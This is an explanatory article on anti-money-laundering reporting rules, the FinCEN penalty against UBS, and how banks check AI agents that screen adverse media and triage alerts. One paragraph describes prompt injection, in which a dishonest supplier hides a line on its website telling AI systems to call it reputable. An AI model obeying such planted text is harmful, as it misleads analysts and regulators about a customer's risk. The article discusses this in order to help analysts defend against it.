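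In the Tarn Street case the bank has a suspect, so it can't use the extension. The deadline is 21 October, counting from 21 September, when the investigator found Tresk in both registers. A supervisor might count from the alert, which would make the deadline 14 October. The bank's report on 2 October meets both dates.

If the activity continues, the bank may have to report again. In 2000 FinCEN suggested doing so at least every 90 days, and many people came to treat this as a duty to review every reported customer separately. In answers to common questions published on 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four banking agencies wrote that no such duty exists and that a bank may rely on its normal monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed. If a bank prefers the old cycle, its second report covers the 90 days after the first report and is due within 120 days of it. For Tarn Street, the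 90 days would end on 31 December and the second report would be due by 30 January 2027.

Under the same answers, a US bank doesn't have to document a decision not to report. If it chooses to, "a short, concise statement" will probably be enough in most cases, with more detail for complex ones. The agencies added that they were clarifying the law, not changing it. In remarks quoted by LexBlog, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledged banks' complaints that supervisors expected ever more paperwork for these decisions. The law firm WilmerHale, cited by PYMNTS, described the result as a "defensive documentation" culture.

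By contrast, a regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024 will require banks, from 10 July 2027, to keep a record of each assessment of possibly suspicious activity, whether or not they file a report. The record must include the information they considered and the result. Banks must keep it for five years after the customer relationship ends, or after a one-off transaction, and then normally delete the personal data.

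EU banks must report "promptly" rather than within a fixed number of days, and must hold any payment they suspect until they have reported it. If the authorities give no other instruction within three working days, the bank may let the payment go ahead after weighing the risks. The US reporting rule does not require such a hold. The report format still varies between EU countries. In July 2026 AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, opened a consultation on a common format.

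A short note on a closed alert is worth the few minutes it takes, even where the law doesn't require one. One line is enough if the software counted a returned payment as spending. If the analyst closes an alert despite a serious newspaper allegation, the note should explain why the allegation didn't change the outcome, because the next analyst will find the same article.

### The ban on tipping off

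A US bank and its staff may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence. If a bank receives a subpoena for one, it must refuse and inform FinCEN. It may show the report to law enforcement and the agencies that supervise it. The ban doesn't cover the underlying facts and documents, as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns of the report. The bank could therefore ask Tarn Street for a bill of lading, as it might ask any importer, but it shouldn't mention that an investigator found Tresk in two registers.

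The EU ban that applies from 2027 starts at an earlier stage. A bank may not even tell the customer that it is assessing the payments, so an analyst can break the ban before anyone has decided to report.

In Britain, tipping off is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act* (2002), the person must have learned the information through work in a regulated business such as banking or law, and disclosing it must be likely to prejudice an investigation. Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA "tipping off" offence* describes the first appeal ruling on one part of the offence, *R v Osmond* (2026). William Osmond, a solicitor, told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property purchase, and later discussed with him how to answer. Osmond argued that the client already knew about the wider investigation, which the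 press had covered extensively. The court upheld his conviction because the client hadn't known that investigators were examining this particular purchase. Prosecutors had to show only that the disclosure was likely to harm the investigation, not that it did.

Osmond acted deliberately, but Burges Salmon point out that the offence doesn't require intent, so a careless phone call could be enough. The safest course is to ask for documents in the same words the bank uses with every customer, and to keep notes about a report out of files that branch staff can open.

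### Bad news that UBS found and set aside

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, often had adverse information about its clients and failed to weigh it. In its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), FinCEN fined the firm $125 million, which it says is a record for a broker under the US anti-money-laundering law. UBS admitted the facts. Much of the order concerns software that failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency transfers, but it also describes how staff handled news about wealthy clients between 2019 and 2023.

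One of them, whom FinCEN calls Individual C, was a Russian oligarch ranked by the press among the world's richest people. A periodic review found more than 150 articles about him, and staff read the first 25. Reading a selection can be reasonable, since many articles are copies of others, but someone has to group the copies and start with the most serious allegations. Staff who read only the first 25 would miss any allegation that appears only further down the list.

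Some of the articles linked Individual C to an alleged scheme that moved billions of euros offshore through a sports team. His financial adviser at UBS replied that Individual C "simply doesn't have the funds" and recommended disregarding the articles. Staff accepted this without scrutiny. The claim was odd given Individual C's reputed wealth, and it wasn't an independent check, because the adviser had based it on conversations with another UBS company and with Individual C himself.

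UBS also dismissed criticism of how he had first made his fortune, in the privatisations of the 1990s, as "only speculations" because nobody had taken him to court. The lack of a court case is relevant, but it doesn't answer the criticism.

UBS accepted him with conditions, including closer monitoring and limits on payments to third parties. Customer 4, one of his companies, then sent more than $60 million, about three quarters of it to third parties. An exception may have covered some of these payments, but FinCEN found no sign that UBS had reasonably checked who owned the recipients.

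In another case, UBS found several reports linking the brother of a Cypriot company's owner to the Troika Laundromat, a network of dozens of offshore shell companies. The brother had given the owner $40 million. UBS staff nevertheless concluded in an internal memo that there was "no formal negative news" about him. The company later received about ten times as much money by wire as UBS had expected, and nobody investigated properly.

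A third client was an American professor who had moved to Russia in 2013 to work at a technical university with state support. His UBS profile still listed him at a university in the United States. Over eight years he received more than $2 million in transfers from his own account in Russia, two of which set off alerts. UBS closed both alerts without further investigation, relying on public reports that he worked at the Russian university. It didn't add the job to his profile until it reviewed its clients with ties to Russia in 2022. The reports could explain why his money came from Russia, but they should also have led UBS to reconsider the low risk rating it had given him when he worked in the United States.

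FinCEN also describes an alert that a reviewer escalated because money seemed to be passing straight through the account of a customer based in Mexico. The investigator did not meaningfully analyze that pattern. The draft closure in the Tarn Street case has the same fault, because it discusses other matters but not the reason for the alert. FinCEN now requires an outside consultant to check whether UBS's second-level investigators address the concerns that first-level reviewers raised.

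FinCEN wrote with hindsight, and the order doesn't establish that the press allegations were true. It criticises UBS for setting them aside without adequate reasons. Under the 2025 guidance, a US bank needn't document why it didn't file a SAR. It still has to understand its customers' risks, though, and it will struggle to defend a judgement about them if nobody wrote down the reasons.

### Filing to be safe

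Fines like this encourage defensive reporting, in which a bank reports activity mainly to protect itself. The maximum penalty for each wilful failure to report is $71,545 or the value of the transaction (capped at $286,184), whichever is higher. In these cases "wilful" includes reckless disregard. The analyst has already reviewed the alert, so the extra work is mostly writing and filing the report. FinCEN estimates that a SAR takes about two hours. At an assumed $60 an hour that is $120, so filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a $71,545 fine exceeds about 1 in 600.

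The law adds to the imbalance by making it safer to report than not to. US rules protect a bank from liability to the people it reports, and the EU regulation does the same for reports made in good faith. In Britain, the *Proceeds of Crime Act* makes it a crime for the bank's nominated officer, who receives staff suspicions, to fail to report "as soon as is practicable" without a reasonable excuse.

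Analysts have good reasons to report when in doubt. One bank sees only part of a scheme, and a weak report can become useful when an investigator compares it with reports from other banks. If the Tarn Street money came from a fraud in Ohio, the police there might already be looking for Owen Tresk. The legal threshold for reporting is also deliberately low, so the law may require even a doubtful report.

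The argument against filing weak reports is that they use up investigators' time. In Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a former IRS criminal investigator recalls that his training case began with a prompt, well-documented SAR, but that in the field he found many reports based largely on cash activity and thresholds. The Treasury has taken up this complaint. In a statement from FinCEN (2025), Hurley promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity". As a first step, the October guidance states that cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting threshold don't require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the threshold.

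Whether filing more reports helps depends largely on how investigators use them. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports, of which 200 are useful, and then lower their standards and file 2,000, of which 250 are useful. An investigator with time to read 500 at random would find about 100 useful ones before the change and only about 62 after it. But an investigator who searches the database for a suspect's name loses very little from the extra volume and gains 50 useful reports. Agencies do both, and they run tens of millions of searches each year, which suggests that searching by name is common.

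Customers are worse off in either case. UBS decided to end its relationships with the professor and another client, whom prosecutors had charged with sanctions violations, at about the time it reported them. It had substantial reasons in both cases, but a bank may also end its relationship with an innocent customer whom it reported only to be safe. The ban on tipping off prevents the bank from giving the report as a reason.

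Nobody has good data on how many SARs are defensive. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports that filings grew 8 percent in 2025, but more crime or better detection could also raise the total. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a finding by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 percent of currency transaction reports in FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. That figure is weak evidence about SARs, because banks file currency transaction reports automatically for cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything.

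The GAO also found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on how they used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Anthony (2026), of the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of financial surveillance, argues that FinCEN still fails to publish the data the law requires for judging whether the system works. Without such data, neither the system's defenders nor its critics can show how many weak reports are filed for each one that yields a useful lead.

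The content of reports matters as well as the number filed. In 2022 UBS filed two SARs on 157 transfers worth $20 million, made by a company connected with a former Latin American official. Neither mentioned a business to which the company had sent, or tried to send, several transfers in 2020. The business claimed to market produce for a Mexican fruit and vegetable farm but actually collected campaign money for a political party. UBS reported two of the 2020 transfers only in 2024. FinCEN concluded that the omission had made the 2022 reports less useful to law enforcement.

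## Checking searches and conclusions produced by AI

UBS staff read 25 of the more than 150 articles about Individual C. An AI agent could have read them all in a few minutes. An agent is a language model that can repeatedly use tools, such as a search engine and the bank's customer files, without a person choosing each step. It gives the analyst a draft conclusion with citations, and the analyst has to decide how much of it to believe. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success now depends less on getting information quickly than on recognising when not to trust a machine's account of it.

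### How an agent screens a name

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built at the University of Luxembourg to search for adverse media about a person. The agent searches Google for the person's name, plus any details the bank supplies, such as a birth date or employer, and takes the top ten results. It skips social media, directory sites and file types it can't read. It then downloads the remaining pages, removes menus and advertisements, and cuts the text into short overlapping passages. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which lets the program find the passages most relevant to a question.

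The language model gives each page three scores from 0 to 1, with a written reason for each. The scores rate its confidence that the page describes a person with this name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. The model then uses all the scores and reasons to produce a final risk score, also from 0 to 1, and a short summary. More elaborate agents plan several searches in advance and choose new ones as they read, but follow much the same stages.

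The identity question is only whether the page describes "a person named" Giorgos Hadjigeorgiou, for example, so a page about a different man with that name would deserve a high score. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may merge people who share a name, or fail to connect two spellings of one person's name. The agent also reads only English, so in the invented furniture case it would probably miss a Greek-language report of the director's trial. It gives old news the same weight as recent news and leaves out any page that fails to load.

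The agent separated very different groups of people. Across three language models, its average score ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for leading computer scientists, 0.06 to 0.09 for politicians and other public officials, 0.17 to 0.18 for people on financial regulators' watchlists, and 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions. But these groups make the test fairly easy. A search for a prolific scientist mostly finds scientific papers, while the hard case for a bank is an unknown customer who shares a name with a fraudster. For a sanctioned person, the agent may just find news of the sanctions, which a search of the sanctions list would have revealed anyway.

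The watchlist result is the least reassuring. Regulators had warned about, fined or banned the people on these lists, yet those people scored at most 0.179 on average. Since scores can't be below zero, no more than 36 percent of them could have scored 0.5 or higher (0.179/0.5 ≈ 0.36). A bank that investigated only scores of at least 0.5 would therefore have skipped at least 64 percent of them. Some may have deserved a low score, for example because they had only received a small fine for late paperwork, but the published averages don't show how many.

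### Tying each claim to evidence

An agent's summary can be well written and still contain claims that its sources don't support. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a way to reduce this in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. Their system works from the bank's own evidence, such as the customer's profile, payments, internal policies and earlier cases, and gives each item a code. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite codes for its factual claims and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. Another program then checks that every cited code exists and that the amounts and dates match the evidence. If any check fails, the program sends the draft back with a specific correction.

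A genuine citation can still be decorative, meaning that the model would have reached the same conclusion without it. To detect this, the system runs counterfactual checks. It might remove a high-risk payee from the case to see whether the recommendation changes, or withdraw a cited document to see whether the explanation stops relying on it.

Torres and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic alerts modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They compared a language model working alone with one that received retrieved evidence, and with the full system:

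| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited item contains the names and figures mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

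Retrieved evidence made the biggest difference, but errors remained. If each sentence has an 88 percent chance of being supported and the errors are independent, a ten-sentence draft has only a 28 percent chance (0.88 to the tenth power) of being fully supported. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would raise that chance, but an analyst who checks two citations out of ten could easily miss a bad one.

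The 88 percent figure also comes from a lenient test, which only checks whether the names and numbers appear in the cited item. A sentence stating that a court convicted Hadjigeorgiou in 2019 could pass even if the cited article reported his acquittal that year. The full system still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. The data are synthetic and the paper doesn't name the language models, so the percentages don't reliably predict results at a real bank, and the improvement from one column to the next is more informative.

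### Drafting a suspicious activity report

Agents can also draft the SAR. Before building the system described in *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues tried giving raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were good for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved. Those models are now several generations old.

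Co-Investigator AI divides the work among specialised agents. One program hides sensitive customer details before the data go to an outside language model, and another identifies the likely types of crime. A planning agent then selects which specialised agents to run, such as those that examine the speed of payments or the countries involved. An external-intelligence agent collects news, sanctions entries and regulators' warnings, and a writing agent combines the results into a draft for an investigator to edit.

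A validation agent compares the draft with the original transaction data and the specialists' findings. This is a good way to catch a wrong total or a missing payment, but it doesn't independently check the findings. If the external-intelligence agent attributes a stranger's conviction to the customer, a draft that repeats the mistake will match the finding.

Six investigators at a large financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these ratings to percentages and conclude that the drafts are 70 percent complete and save around 61 percent of investigators' time. The ratings can't support that conclusion, because they record opinions rather than hours, and the efficiency rating is barely above the middle of the scale.

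### KYBench: searching the web for bad news

In April 2026, the software company Taktile published *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a more direct test of web searching. It covered 47 real businesses, ranging from a bistro with a clean record to companies with fraud convictions or links to organised crime. Compliance specialists recorded which of nine categories of adverse media applied to each business. AI agents then did the same task, using eight language models in 31 configurations.

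The main measure of accuracy combines precision, the share of flagged categories that were correct, with recall, the share of correct categories that the agent flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

KYBench uses an adjusted version in which a finding that the specialist missed counts as correct if a later check confirms it. A separate evidence score weights each source by the stage of the legal case (35 percent), the publisher's credibility (30 percent), how recent the source is (20 percent) and how clearly it describes the company's role (15 percent). A source about the wrong company gets no weight, and citing it brings a penalty.

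| Model | Adjusted F1 | Evidence score | Cost per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.3% | 0.472 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% | 0.529 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 0.414 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 0.379 | $0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 0.492 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 0.454 | $0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 0.485 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.2% | 0.430 | $0.001 |

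About half of the evidence score depends on citing the same pages as the specialist, so a score of 0.529 doesn't mean that half the sources were bad. The agent sometimes chose better sources than the specialist did. For Ozy Media, a company whose chief executive was convicted of fraud in 2024, the agent cited Justice Department press releases, while the specialist cited news reports of the same conviction.

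The top F1 figure, 90.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, is doubtful. Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 66.7 percent and a recall of 43.8 percent for the model, which give an F1 of about 53 percent by their own formula. The model also ran out of room for text on more than a fifth of complex cases and failed to finish them. A report from an agent that stops early in this way can look complete.

The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan its investigation around possible risks raised its adjusted F1 from 77.9 to 87.7 percent. Replacing "Research adverse media for" with "Identify regulatory and financial crime risks for" raised it from 77.1 to 87.1 percent. Limiting the search to 15 steps worked better than allowing 50. A bank therefore can't assume that a vendor's result will hold after somebody edits the prompt. Ahn and colleagues recommend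 testing each change on at least 20 businesses with known answers.

Every false positive in the test cited a real page. In 69 percent of them, the agent flagged something genuine but marginal, such as an old story, an unproven allegation or the misconduct of someone with a minor role in the business. Only 1.5 percent concerned the wrong company. This suggests that invented sources are a smaller problem than they used to be, at least when the agent has a good search tool. All the agents used a service that ranks official documents above news and commentary. But the figures don't include what the agents missed. The subjects were also companies, and agents may well confuse people with common names more often.

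The agents also gave different answers to the same question. In three identical runs on each business, Claude Opus 4.6 reached consistent verdicts 83.3 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.5 percent and GPT-5.2 Pro 71.1 percent. In one example, all three runs found the same settled discrimination lawsuit against a Kansas oilfield company, but one run flagged the company and the other two cleared it. Ahn and colleagues think senior analysts disagree about as often, which is plausible, but a bank that runs the agent only once can't see the disagreement.

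### Two claims that need more evidence

Ahn and colleagues report that the agents produced better evidence than human analysts, averaging 14.60 points out of 20 against 13.50. The scores came from a language model that could check facts on the web and wasn't told which reports came from people, but it may still score the kind of report that language models write higher. In a separate test, a model compared pairs of reports and chose the better one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first in that test although its adjusted F1 was the second lowest of the eight, so a persuasive report is evidently not always accurate.

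The Ozy Media comparison shows how much the result depends on the scoring. The judge gave the agent 19 points and the specialist 17, mainly because the specialist had mistakenly labelled two reports of a conviction as allegations. But the specialist had also filed an article reporting that the chief executive's sentence had been commuted. Ahn and colleagues accept that this was new information, and an analyst would want to know it.

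The other claim is that a bank can send only the uncertain cases to people and cut analysts' work by 93 percent without losing quality. The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a person reviews cases below 70. In the test this was 6.7 percent of cases, or about three of the 47 businesses, far too few to show that the method is safe. Also, if verdicts varied for about 17 percent of businesses, as in the consistency results, and people reviewed only 6.7 percent, more than half of the inconsistent cases would never have reached a person.

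### L1 AML Bench: deciding the alert

Bretton AI, which sells AI agents to banks, released a benchmark in December 2026 that, unlike KYBench, tests whether an agent can decide what to do with an alert. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results for 14 models on 79 first-level investigations. A model passed a case only if it made the right decision about escalation and wrote an accurate record that the bank could defend.

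Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 43 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 40 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 37 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 34 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol at 33 percent. With 79 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so the order could easily change on another set of alerts. For cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was only 13 percent.

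Across all models, 65 percent of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28 percent of attempts both matched and met the standard for the record. More than half of the matching decisions came with inadequate reasoning or documentation, so an analyst who agrees with an agent's recommendation can't assume that its explanation is adequate for the case file.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than data. The models often had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. In KYBench, by contrast, agents often flagged too much. The two results are compatible because a model can list every unflattering article about a company and still fail to identify why a series of payments is suspicious.

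All 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. The average pass rate was 28 percent, so if the models had failed independently, the chance of all 14 failing a given case would have been about 1 percent (0.72 to the fourteenth power), or less than one case in the whole test. The models clearly tend to fail on the same cases, so a second model is a much weaker check on the first than it sounds, even if it comes from a different company.

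Some of those 24 cases may have had debatable answers. Randall doesn't explain how Bretton settled the analysts' decisions. He also doesn't say whether the models could search the web, and he names only the top five, so it is unclear whether Bretton tested the newest ones. A bank also can't apply the 65 percent figure to its own alerts. If only 4 percent of them should be reported, software that closed every alert would match a perfect analyst's reporting decisions 96 percent of the time but miss every alert that should be reported.

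*Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test. The evaluation firm Cove Labs tried models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and even the best models gave the wrong risk rating about a third of the time.

Taktile and Bretton both have a commercial interest in their results. Taktile's results make agents look ready for use, while Bretton's make general-purpose models look inadequate on their own, which could help it sell its specialised software. In a product announcement ten months earlier, Bretton AI (2026) wrote that AI workflows "excel" at high-volume, repetitive first-level reviews. A specialised product may do better than the models in the benchmark, but a buyer should ask for its results on the same 79 cases.

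### How to check an agent's draft

Suppose an agent examines the invented furniture alert and gives the analyst this draft:

> A Limassol court convicted Giorgos Hadjigeorgiou, the supplier's director, of fraud in June 2019 (source A). Police investigated him again in 2023 (source B). The customer's €48,000 payment to his company is four times its largest earlier payment. I recommend escalating the alert.

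The analyst should start with the agent's log, which lists its queries, the pages it opened, the pages it rejected and any that failed to load. If the system doesn't keep a log, nobody can tell whether "no further adverse media" means that the agent searched thoroughly or that a newspaper's paywall blocked it.

Next, the analyst opens every cited page and finds the sentence that supports the claim. Source A is a short English summary that links to the Limassol newspaper's article. The original article confirms the conviction and adds that it was for issuing false invoices. The analyst should cite and save the original.

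Torres and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions aimed at the language model. A dishonest supplier could add a line to its website telling AI systems to describe the company as reputable. The line might be invisible in a browser, but the analyst can find it in the page's code. Text on the subject's own website should never be the only reason for closing an alert.

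The analyst then checks the director's identity again by comparing each page with the bank's file, because the agent's statement that the people match isn't evidence. Source A gives the director's age and company, and both match the file. Source B describes a 61-year-old builder from Paphos, while the supplier's director is 52 and lives in Limassol. The second investigation concerned someone else, so the analyst should remove it from the draft.

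Opening the agent's citations checks only what it found, so the analyst also has to look for what it missed by searching in ways it didn't. In this case the log shows six queries, all in English and containing words such as "fraud" or "laundering". The analyst searches in Greek, adds the word for "appeal", and finds a 2021 judgment in the CyLaw database. In it, the Supreme Court quashed the conviction because the prosecution hadn't shown that Hadjigeorgiou knew the invoices were false.

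Running the same agent again is a poor substitute for this search because it can't reveal a source that the agent has no way of finding. If an agent finds an article in 70 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of three runs will find it about 97 percent of the time. But if the article is in Greek and the agent reads only English, all three will miss it. Repeated runs are still good for showing that a verdict is borderline.

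Finally, the analyst tests the conclusion separately from the facts. Ideally, the analyst writes down a decision before reading the agent's recommendation, to limit automation bias. The facts that remain after checking are a large payment, a supplier that trades in furniture, and a conviction that an appeal court quashed. The court's reasons don't settle who wrote the false invoices, so the analyst shouldn't ignore the case completely. But the grounds for escalating are much weaker than in the draft, and an invoice and a customs declaration might resolve the matter.

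The same test matters even more when an agent recommends closure. The first-level analyst's draft in the invented Tarn Street case would have passed a citation check even though it ignored the reason for the alert. The analyst should therefore ask which sentence in a draft addresses that reason.

An analyst can also apply the removal test of Torres and colleagues by hand, setting aside the most important piece of evidence, such as a conviction, and asking whether the conclusion should change. If the system allows it, the analyst can also rerun the agent without that document. If the agent still recommends escalation, either it has another good reason, which it should state, or it wasn't relying on the conviction.

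Software can reliably confirm that links work, quotations appear on the cited pages and totals match the ledger. That leaves the analyst more time to check identities, look for missing sources and make judgements.

Checking also reduces the savings from using an agent. KYBench puts a manual search at about 30 minutes and $30, compared with roughly a dollar for the best agent, which is a saving of about 97 percent if no one checks the result. If an analyst spends ten minutes checking it at the same hourly rate, the total rises to about $11 and the saving falls to just under two thirds.

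The record should show which work the agent did and which the analyst did. For the furniture alert, a few sentences would be enough: "The agent found the 2019 conviction. I confirmed it in the original article and found the 2021 appeal judgment, which the agent had missed. I rejected source B because the age and town differ." Notes like this will help the bank find any other cases where the agent makes the same mistake.

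### What banks use agents for now

FIS, a large supplier of banking software, has worked with the AI company Anthropic to build an agent for money-laundering investigations. According to FinTech Global's *FIS taps Anthropic to automate AML with AI agents*, the agent gathers evidence from the bank's core systems when a case opens, compares the customer's activity with known laundering patterns, and presents the highest-risk cases to investigators. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic, FIS Developing Financial Crimes Agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers are working inside FIS to help design it. The Canadian bank BMO and the American bank Amalgamated were among the first to work with the agent, and FIS opened it to all US banks in October 2026, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

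Rolfe notes in *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks’ AML burden* that people still make the final decisions. The investigator reads the evidence package, decides whether the activity is suspicious and is responsible for the result. Since the package comes from the bank's core systems, the investigator may also have to find any foreign court record or company registration that the case needs. FIS expects the agent to cut investigations from hours to minutes, but this estimate does not cover how often the evidence is incomplete or the ranking is wrong.

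*How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's claim that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. This is easier to reconcile with careful checking than a reduction from hours to minutes, although the figure is the bank's own.

Some products also close alerts themselves. Bretton AI tells customers in an update note that the new version of its screening product automatically clears fewer alerts that need escalation. The old version must therefore have cleared some alerts that an analyst should have seen, and "fewer" implies that the new one still does.

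## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs and what helps

At the banks that use the FIS agent, a person still makes the final decision. That protects the bank only if the person notices when the agent is wrong. In experiments, people often follow a machine's wrong advice, even on questions they usually get right alone.

### Too much trust and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output. An analyst in the invented furniture case would make one by accepting the agent's claim that police investigated the supplier's director in 2023, when the article was about a builder from Paphos. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something the machine left out, such as the 2021 judgment that quashed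 the director's conviction.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one, by Matzen and colleagues, people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. In another, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions about mammograms. The less experienced radiologists made more errors of commission, but radiologists at every level of experience made errors of omission about equally often.

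People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. To measure both problems, experimenters usually count how many of the AI's wrong answers people accept and how many of its right answers they reject. In preliminary results from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants accepted 65 percent of wrong recommendations and rejected 18 percent of right ones.

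### What alert work encourages

Most alerts are harmless, and only about 4 percent led to a report in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. An agent that recommends closure is therefore usually right, and so is an analyst who agrees without checking. Romeo and Conti note that people check a system less once they see it as reliable. Few analysts would still read each recommendation as carefully as the first after three hundred correct closures in a row.

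Closing an alert also takes less work than escalating it, since a closure may need one line while an escalation needs an explanation and copies of the evidence. If the bank sets a daily quota, an analyst who escalates doubtful cases falls behind a colleague who closes them. Feedback on past decisions is too scarce to correct this.

The same conditions can produce distrust. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people often stop relying on an aid because of its false alarms. An analyst who has seen hundreds of false alarms from the monitoring software may dismiss the alert that matters. An analyst who doubts an alert will close it, as will one who believes the agent's recommendation to close it. Fear of a fine, by contrast, makes a recommendation to report easier to accept.

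In some queues, most alerts are worth pursuing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. In its first month with three full-time analysts, the share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61 percent to over 89 percent. A lazy reviewer of such a queue would tend to escalate every alert, which would harm innocent customers.

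### Experiments with analysts

The experiment closest to analysts' actual work took place at a bank in Georgia. For the master's dissertation *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 of the roughly 60 people in the bank's anti-money-laundering division. They reviewed a contract in Slovak, summarised a company profile in Russian, screened a company for adverse media and checked the background of someone opening an account. Everyone did two tasks with a language-model tool and two by hand, and half the group used the tool for the tasks that the other half did by hand.

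Tasks took an average of 13.8 minutes with the tool and 28.5 minutes by hand. Accuracy was 83.9 percent with the tool and 78.3 percent without it, and tasks done with the tool needed fewer corrections afterwards (0.71 per task, compared with 1.23).

The participants were real analysts, and the time saving is far too large to be chance. But they were all volunteers from one bank, and two of the four tasks were in foreign languages, which favours a tool that can translate. The dissertation's abstract also describes five tasks and separate groups, which does not match the design in its methods chapter.

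The main limitation is that Bagashvili didn't report how often the tool was wrong or what people did when it was. If the tool makes fewer errors than people working alone, average accuracy can rise even when they accept every error it makes. The experiment therefore doesn't measure automation bias, though it is good evidence that AI can speed up this work and perhaps improve it slightly.

When staff worked by hand, those who were more satisfied with a task tended to have done it more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), but the correlation was only 0.09 when they used the tool. Analysts who rely on a feeling that the work went well may therefore be worse at judging their results when AI has helped.

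Fraud analysts do similar work, though they review individual purchases rather than patterns of laundering. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts saw explanations of a fraud model's scores. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), they reviewed 500 transactions for each of three types of explanation. One analyst ignored explanations that made no sense and so worked faster. Another double-checked them but expected to speed up as trust grew, which could lead to automation bias. One analyst also found the test much less stressful than normal work because there were far fewer transactions to review in the time available. Experiments may therefore understate how often people take shortcuts on a real shift.

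### Experiments with other people

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), later published in the Harvard Data Science Review, directly measured how often people catch errors. The 2,784 participants were American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rather than analysts. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and made the first three either all correct or all incorrect to test the effect of first impressions. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were incorrect.

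Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. An analyst who can close an alert with one line but must write a page to escalate it has a similar incentive to close it. The effect in the study was small, though, and the participants who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate overall (68 percent against 66) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Neither first impressions nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made a meaningful difference. Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate.

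The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. In alert work, the equivalents might be, respectively, a wrong total, somebody else's conviction, and a conclusion that correct facts don't support. Errors of judgement, like the last of these, were the most common kind for most models in Bretton's benchmark, so the errors that agents make most often may be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

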